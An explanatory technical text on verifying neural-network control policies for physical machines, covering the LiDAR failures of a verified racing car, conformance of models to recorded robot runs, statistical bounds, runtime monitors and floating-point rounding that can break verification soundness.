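Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the middle of the corridor stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the turn. They divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, checked each piece with Verisig, and used smaller pieces when a proof failed. The successful proofs took between 53 and 466 hours of processor time per policy.

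The researchers ran the car first with most of the reflective surfaces in the corridor covered, then with them uncovered. Each policy drove the car ten times in each setting, and a run counted as safe if the car did not touch a wall.

| Policy | Units per layer | Piece size in the proof | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 1 | 64 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 2 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
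| DDPG 3 | 64 | not verified | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 1 | 128 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 2 | 128 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 3 | 128 | not verified | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 1 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 2 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 1 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 2 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

The ten verified policies crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 with them uncovered. The two unverified policies crashed in 1 of 20 covered runs and 12 of 20 uncovered runs. The unverified policies therefore did just as well as the verified ones in the covered corridor, although Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour there. The training algorithm made a larger difference. In the uncovered corridor, TD3 policies completed 50 of 60 runs safely and DDPG policies completed 22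 of 60.

The published table lists 5 safe runs in the uncovered corridor for the second TD3 policy with 128 units, but the preprint by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) lists 9, so this entry is uncertain.

### Which assumption failed

With the surfaces uncovered, reflected rays caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a beam, the sensor reports no obstacle in that direction. In the example above, it would read 5 metres instead of 1.92. The environment model allows only 1.92, so the proof does not cover this observation or guarantee anything about what the car does next. At full speed and full steering, a car in the middle of the corridor reaches a wall in less than 0.7 seconds, so about seven wrong decisions in a row are enough to cause a crash.

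Errors in the equations of motion cannot explain the difference between the two settings, because covering the surfaces changed neither the car nor the policies. Covering them reduced the twelve policies' total crashes from 48 in 120 runs to 11. Ivanov and colleagues also attribute the remaining crashes to LiDAR faults, because they could not eliminate every reflection.

The equations are still an approximation. The full version includes the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. Ivanov and colleagues set this angle to zero because most tools cannot handle its formula, and found no significant loss of accuracy. The formula gives 7.6 degrees at full steering, which is not negligible, but the simplified equations are exact for the point midway between the rear wheels if the car doesn't skid. Ivanov and colleagues add that established techniques could provide worst-case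 error bounds for the motion, but their model doesn't include any.

The LiDAR model also has no error term, so the proof assumes that its predictions are exact. With the car standing still, more than 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 centimetres of the prediction. Even errors this small mean that, strictly speaking, the proof did not cover the safe runs either. The policies seem to tolerate errors of a few centimetres, but the proof does not establish this.

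Loose bounds may explain why Verisig could not verify the third DDPG policy with 64 units, but they cannot make a verified car crash.

### What missing rays cost in proofs

A sound model of missing rays would let the solver choose at every step which rays fail. If $\bar y_i$ is the correct distance for ray $i$ and at most $m$ rays fail at once, the constraints are

$$y_i=(1-b_i)\,\bar y_i+5\,b_i,\qquad b_i\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_i b_i\le m.$$

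With 21 rays and $m=5$, this allows 27,896 patterns of missing rays per step.

For at least four of the verified policies, a better solver would not help, because the property is false in this model. Ivanov and colleagues simulated these four with five random rays missing near the turn, and all of them crashed in some runs:

| Policy | Safe in simulation, five rays missing | Safe in the uncovered corridor |
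|---|---|---|
| DDPG 1, 64 units | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 2, 128 units | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3 1, 64 units | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 1, 128 units | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The policies rank in much the same order in the simulation as in the real corridor, which supports the diagnosis. Ivanov and colleagues also tried to train a policy that tolerates missing rays, but failed with both algorithms.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, train a classifier on the recordings from the track. Given the car's pose and the correct scan, it predicts which rays will fail, and the model sets those rays to 5 metres. This replaces the free choice of failed rays with one predicted pattern per pose. In simulations with the version they later used for verification, all twelve policies still crashed, in 2% to 84% of runs depending on the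 policy.

Waite and colleagues therefore added a *denoiser*, a small network meant to restore the correct scan before the policy receives it. With the denoiser, they proved that the second TD3 policy with 64 units takes the turn safely. Adding the faults reduced the number of policies with a published proof from ten to one. They report a proof attempt for only this policy, so the others might also be provable with a denoiser.

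The proof also took far more computation. In 2020, Verisig checked this policy in 40 pieces, using about 90 hours of processor time. With the fault classifier and the denoiser added, it needed 8,236 pieces and about 24,600 hours, or 2.8 years on a single processor. The roughly 270-fold increase in processor time is only a rough comparison, because the machines and the exact properties differ.

Even this proof does not extend to the real corridor. The classifier reproduces all 21 rays correctly in 87% of the scans it was trained on. It gets at least one ray wrong in the other 13%, so it approximates the faults but does not over-approximate them. Waite and colleagues had too few recordings to set any aside for testing. For one policy, 88% of simulated runs were safe, compared with 4 of 10 real ones. The proof also assumes that the car starts exactly parallel to the walls. Waite and colleagues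 leave a test on the real car to future work.

### Statistical bounds and filtered scans

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) study the same car in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They bound the error in an estimate of how far the car is from its intended path, instead of modelling the rays. A network and a filter produce this estimate, and a simple rule then steers fully left or fully right, whereas the 2020 policies steer directly from the scan.

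The error bounds come from conformal prediction. In its simplest form, this method sorts the errors from 1,000 recorded runs and uses the 951st smallest as the bound. The error in a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying within that bound if the run takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones. This guarantee would not cover a corridor with different surfaces.

Errors are largest near the corner, so Geng and colleagues divide the track into regions with separate bounds. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced this idea on a simpler system. It adds a transition to the hybrid system for each region, which widens the estimate by that region's bound. A set of states that overlaps two regions then splits into two branches. The racing car's steering rule causes even more branching, because the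 verifier must follow both directions whenever the estimated error could be either positive or negative.

Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit the computation. With at most 25 branches per step, it took 49 hours and proved that the car stays at least 9 centimetres from the walls. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and proved a distance of 21 centimetres. Allowing 500 did not improve the distance further. The result holds with 95% confidence over 5 seconds, and would not satisfy the 30-centimetre requirement of 2020.

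Geng and colleagues report no new runs on the track, and other recent work on LiDAR faults in small racing cars also relies on simulation. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests a safety monitor by removing three or five of the 21 rays from a DDPG policy's input. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) measures how often a car with errors in its scans overtakes an opponent without crashing, but does not prove anything about the car.

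*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a real robot that drives indoors with a verified safety module. The robot's software reduces 1,080 LiDAR measurements to 11, filters out isolated faults and limits every value to between 0 and 3 metres. The paper argues that the module needs no new verification on the robot as long as these inputs stay within the bounds used in the proof.

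Limiting the values keeps them in range but does not make them correct. If a shiny panel deflects all the beams in one direction, the filter has no correct neighbouring measurement to use, and the module may receive a reading of 3 metres when an obstacle is half a metre away. That input is within the verified range, so a proof about the module's response to it still holds. A proof that the robot avoids the obstacle would also need a model of when such readings can occur.

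## Robot experiments: testing whether the model covers the machine

The racing car crashed because its sensor produced readings that the environment model did not allow. Comparing a model with recorded runs of the machine can expose such gaps before anyone relies on a proof. Engineers call a model *conformant* if it covers what the machine does. They use several definitions of conformance, which differ in which properties proved for the model also hold for the machine.

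### What it means to cover a machine

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three versions, drawing on a 2019 survey by Roehm and colleagues. Each compares the machine with the model under the same commands. The outputs are the measured quantities, such as joint angles.

| Version | What the model must reproduce | What carries over to the machine |
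|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output at its time step | "The output never enters the bad region" |
| Trace conformance | Every sequence of outputs | Also claims about order, such as "after a warning, the arm slows down" |
| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of states and outputs | Also claims about the internal state |

Each version implies the ones above it. Simulation conformance is closest to the first section's condition that the transition relation permits every real move.

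Another approach allows small differences between the machine's runs and the model's. Two runs are close, within a time $\tau$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, if the output at every moment of either run is at most $\varepsilon$ from the other run's output at some moment at most $\tau$ earlier or later. Suppose every run of the machine is close to some run of the model. If the model always stays more than $\varepsilon$ away from the bad region, the machine never enters it. If the model always reaches a goal within 5 seconds, the machine comes within $\varepsilon$ of the goal by $5+\tau$ seconds. Allowing a difference in time helps with sudden events such as impacts, where two almost identical runs can differ greatly for an instant.

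### Choosing the smallest disturbance that covers the runs

Engineers can compute a disturbance bound from recordings. Suppose they record three runs of two steps each on the plant from the first section, $x'=x+u+w$ with the policy $u=-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The deviation is the measured next state minus $x+u$, the next state the model predicts without a disturbance.

| Run | Start | After one step | After two steps | Deviations |
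|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.175 | +0.03, −0.09 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.02, +0.02 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.24 | +0.02, +0.03 |

The smallest bound $|w|\le a$ that permits all six moves is $a=0.09$. It solves the linear program of minimising $a$ subject to $-a\le d\le a$ for every deviation $d$. With this bound, the model is simulation-conformant with respect to the three runs.

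Reachset conformance allows a much smaller bound. With run A's commands fixed at $-0.5$ and $-0.265$, the model's range is $0.5\pm a$ after one step and $0.235\pm2a$ after two. The measured values are 0.53 and 0.175, so $a=0.03$ is enough for run A, and it is also enough for runs B and C. But no single run of the model produces both of run A's values, because reaching 0.53 requires a first disturbance of $+0.03$, while reaching 0.175 requires both disturbances to be $-0.03$.

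This makes the smaller bound unsafe in a multi-step query. With $a=0.03$ and an initial state of 1, the modelled state after two steps lies between 0.205 and 0.295, so the solver would prove that it stays above 0.2. But Run A, one of the runs used to set the bound, fell to 0.175.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that connecting systems in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves reachset conformance. The example shows that, for a feedback loop, the analysis has to collect every command that the policy might give at the second step, from $-0.265$ to $-0.235$, and then allow every output that the model permits under any of these commands, from 0.175 to 0.325. That range includes run A. A multi-step query instead follows single runs of the model, so it needs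 at least trace conformance for every sequence of commands that the policy might give.

Models with many variables lead to the same kind of linear program. The modeller chooses the directions in which disturbances may act, and the program finds the widths along each direction that make the predicted sets as small as possible overall. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) extended the method from linear to nonlinear models, including models fitted entirely from data.

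ConfID, the 2026 framework of Lützow and colleagues, handles all three versions. For reachset conformance, its linear program may use different disturbances to match each measurement of a run. For trace conformance, one sequence of disturbances must match them all. For simulation conformance, each step starts again from the measured state. The table shows how often models of a simulated pendulum, each fitted to 200 runs, covered new runs. The simulated pendulum, which stood in for the real machine, was 5% longer than the one in the model.

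| Model fitted for | New runs covered: reachset | Trace | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace conformance | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The reachset-conformant model contained almost every new measurement but could not reproduce any new run. For a simulated quadrotor, trace conformance enlarged the predicted sets by only 1%, while simulation conformance enlarged them by 67%. The program for trace conformance took 1 second, compared with 7 seconds for reachset conformance. A modeller planning a multi-step query therefore gains little by settling for reachset conformance.

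The exact reachable sets of a nonlinear model usually cannot be computed. A safety proof can use a larger set instead, but a conformance test cannot, because a measurement could fall in the part that the model never reaches. ConfID therefore tests the measurements against a linear version of the model, whose reachable sets it can compute exactly. It then adds an extra disturbance to the nonlinear model, large enough to cancel the linear version's error, so that the nonlinear model can reach everything the linear one can. Without the extra disturbance, simulation-conformant models of the quadrotor reproduced about 90% of new runs when the disturbances were small and 70% when they were large. With it, they reproduced about 96%.

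### Six models of one robot arm

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) applied reachset conformance to a real six-joint robot arm in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, later retitled *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems*. The arm's software cancels most of the known forces, so each joint should accelerate exactly as commanded. The model's disturbances represent everything that makes a joint deviate from its command.

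They compared six models. The simplest contains only a joint's position and velocity. The most detailed adds the filter that estimates the velocity and a delay of one 4-millisecond cycle each way for sending commands and measurements. The data came from 33 minutes and 20 seconds of motion under a hand-tuned controller. A new test case started at every sampling instant, which gave 497,880 per joint.

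Starting a test at every instant makes reachset conformance stricter. In the one-dimensional example, run A's second move would become the first move of a separate test, which would raise the bound from 0.03 to 0.09.

The linear program widened each model's disturbances until the model covered all the data, so the models differed only in how much disturbance they needed. For the first joint, the simplest model needed an acceleration disturbance of up to 2.20 radians per second squared, while the most detailed needed 0.76. The most detailed model's predicted sets were about 15 times smaller.

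Liu and colleagues then let an optimiser choose the controller's gains, which determine how strongly it corrects an error, to minimise the predicted tracking error. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain about 25 times the hand-tuned one. The real arm became unstable with the high gains from the models without delay. Covering the new recordings then required disturbances so large that the optimiser found no solution. The most detailed model led to a gain close to the hand-tuned one, and a validation run with the new controller produced no uncovered data on any of the six joints.

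Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to the fact that reachset conformance does not transfer stability from a model to a machine, and to the first recorded runs not having excited the dynamics that mattered at high gains. They therefore propose fitting the model, computing a controller, running the robot and repeating the cycle until new runs show no unexpected behaviour. However, the runs that expose an effect missing from the model may damage the robot or endanger the operator.

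### What a clean test record proves

If even one run falls outside the model, the model doesn't cover the machine. For example, if the machine makes a move with a deviation of 0.12, the assumption $|w|\le0.1$ is false, unless the measurement is wrong. Experiments can't prove that the model covers the machine, however many runs fall within it, because the next run may contain something new.

Independent runs give a statistical bound on how often the model fails to cover the machine's behaviour. If the model fails to cover a run with probability $p$, it covers 300 independent runs with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. So if engineers test a finished model on 300 new independent runs and it covers them all, they have 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of runs. After $n$ runs without a miss, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the model misses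 at most one run in a million takes about three million such runs.

The bound is weaker if the same runs also determined the model. For a model with $d$ fitted widths, Lützow and colleagues show that the probability of missing more than a share $\epsilon$ of future runs is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{n-i}.$$

With one width and 300 runs, this again gives about 1% at 95% confidence. With five widths it gives about 3%.

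Conformal prediction, which supplied the error bounds for the racing car, requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the recorded runs and the new one is equally likely. If this holds, the new run's error exceeds the largest of 300 earlier errors with probability at most $1/301$. This probability is an average over the sets of 300 runs the engineers might have recorded, and it may be higher for the set they actually have.

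The ConfID study compared two ways of using 200 quadrotor runs. One fitted the widths to all the runs. The other fitted them to most of the runs and used conformal prediction on the rest to rescale the result. Both reached roughly the promised average coverage over 50 repetitions. But the models fitted to all the runs covered at least 90% of new runs in every repetition, while coverage by the rescaled models fell below 90% in up to 12 repetitions.

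The 497,880 test cases for the six-joint arm amount to far fewer independent tests, because neighbouring cases share almost all their measurements. The ConfID study includes recordings of a KUKA industrial robot and draws windows of five time steps at random from 34 trajectories. The reachset-conformant model covered about 98% of new windows, but these came from the same 34 trajectories, so the bound does not extend to a new motion or an unfamiliar load.

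Real machines are often too expensive to test enough times for strong bounds. In a study of a car brake, Lützow and colleagues recorded eight runs with different temperatures and surface conditions. They fitted a reachset-conformant model to six runs, and it also contained the other two. If that model has one width for each of its six uncertain quantities, six runs guarantee average coverage of only $1-6/7$, or 14%. They acknowledge that useful guarantees would need far more tests, including some with different brake commands, since all eight runs used the same one. After a change to the brake, no statistical guarantee applies until new data are collected. In the meantime, they suggest enlarging the disturbance set by a margin based on experience and repeating the safety analysis.

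Changing the policy also breaks exchangeability. In the one-dimensional example, every recorded move used $u=-0.5x$, so the recordings lie on a single line in the plane of states and actions. A policy that applies $-0.9$ at $x=1$ leaves this line, and the disturbance may be larger there, for instance because a strong command makes a wheel slip. The six-joint arm became unstable in the same way after a controller with much higher gains replaced the one that produced the data. Engineers therefore need recordings made with the policy they want to verify, or with commands varied enough to cover everything it might do.

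### Proofs about a learned model

Some methods learn the equations of motion themselves from data and then prove safety for the result. VELM, which Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, present, does this while a policy is still learning. It repeats these steps:

1. Record moves of the real system.
2. Search for a formula $f$, built from arithmetic operations, sines and cosines, that predicts the next state from the current state $s$ and action $a$.
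3. Set $\epsilon$ to the largest error of $f$ on any recorded move, and use $s'\in f(s,a)+[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$ as the environment model.
4. Improve the neural policy in this model. Then approximate it with a linear controller whose coefficients change over time, and adjust that controller until a reachability analysis proves it safe in the model.
5. Let the neural policy explore the real system behind a *shield*, which substitutes the linear controller's action whenever the policy's own action might lead outside the region proved safe.

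The error interval is necessary even when the formula looks right. For a cart that balances a pole, the learned equation for the pole's angular velocity contains the term $0.3\cos(\theta-1.58)$, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright. With the printed coefficients, a motionless, upright pole gains an angular velocity of about $-0.003$ radians per second in one step without any force, whereas a real pole would, by symmetry, stay still. An interval at least that wide covers the error.

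The interval covers every recorded move, so the learned model is simulation-conformant with respect to the recordings. Wang and Zhu assume that, with enough data, the model also contains the next state with high probability for every other state and action. The recordings cannot establish this for regions that no policy has visited. The method also starts with an unshielded policy, because no model exists yet. Wang and Zhu report far fewer safety violations than with earlier methods. Their definition of safe exploration permits a small probability of unsafe behaviour in later rounds.

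A proof about the real system also needs a bound on the deviation at states that were not recorded. Suppose that, under the given policy, the deviation in the one-dimensional example depends only on the state and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of $x$. The six recorded moves began at 0.28, 0.42, 0.53, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Every state between 0.28 and 1 is within 0.1 of one of these, so the deviation there is at most $0.09+0.5\cdot0.1=0.14$. At $x=0$, the nearest recorded move began 0.28 away, so the bound rises to 0.23.

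The limit on how fast the deviation changes has to come from physics, since a finite number of recordings cannot rule out that it jumps between two of them. If the deviation also contains noise, the noise needs its own bound. A policy that takes actions other than those recorded needs recordings spread over actions as well as states.

### Checking the model during operation

Tests before deployment cannot cover later changes to the machine, so some systems also check the model while they run. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such checks from a model in differential dynamic logic, the logic used for the aircraft control envelopes. It also produces a proof that the checks match the model. A *model monitor* tests whether the model permits the change from one measured state to the next. A *controller monitor* tests each action before the machine carries it out.

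For the one-dimensional plant, the model monitor computes $x_{t+1}-x_t-u_t$ and checks that it lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. It can detect a violation from a single move, whereas the betting monitor for probabilistic models needs many observations. If sensor noise can make each reading wrong by up to 0.02, the computed deviation can be wrong by up to 0.04. To catch every violation, the monitor then has to raise an alarm whenever the size of the computed deviation exceeds 0.06, which also causes alarms for harmless moves such as run A's second step. Only a computed deviation larger than 0.14 proves that the model is wrong.

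The model monitor detects a violation only after it has happened. The disturbance of 0.25 from the first section takes the state past the limit of 0.7 in a single step, so no fallback can help. A fallback therefore needs a second model that allows larger disturbances than the first. Suppose disturbances above 0.1 are possible but never exceed 0.19. A step that violates the first model takes the state to at most 0.69, which is still safe. If the fallback applies $u=-x$ from then on, the next state is at most 0.19.

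Engineers have to prove that the fallback works under the wider model from every state in which an alarm can occur, and that the machine can switch to it in time. The fallback must also not depend on whatever has failed. VELM's linear controller does not meet this last requirement because its proof uses the same learned model as the shield, so it protects against bad actions by the neural policy but not against errors in the model. Likewise, a fallback that steered the racing car using the same LiDAR as the policy would get no reading of the wall whenever the policy got none.

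### When the deployed network computes something else

The transfer argument in the first section also requires the deployed policy to choose the same actions as its copy in the query. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this can fail even if both use the same weights. Verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its intermediate results, so its output depends on the numerical precision and the order of operations.

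In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it rounds $2^{53}+1$ to $2^{53}$, but gives 1 when the computer adds the 1 last. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it may change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the exact result correctly and still miss a result that the deployed network produces. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of operations, and every well-known verifier they tested wrongly certified at least some of them. The experiments show that an attacker could hide unsafe behaviour from a verifier. They do not show how often rounding changes an ordinary policy's decisions, because the networks were designed to exploit the gap between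 exact and deployed results.

One remedy is to fix the hardware, precision and order of operations, and to have the verifier use the same order and rounding rules. Another is to bound the rounding error for every possible order. For a sum of $n$ products, a standard bound is roughly $n$ times the relative rounding error of one operation times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 64 products of size at most 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, this bound is about 0.00025. Errors from early layers pass through later ones, so the modeller must carry the bound through the whole network to get a total error $\eta$ for each output.

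For a policy with a continuous action, the query can then use $u=\pi(o)+e$, where $e$ is a nondeterministic input with $|e|\le\eta$. If the policy picks the action with the highest score, the query has to allow every action whose exact score is within $2\eta$ of the highest, because rounding could give any of them the highest computed score.
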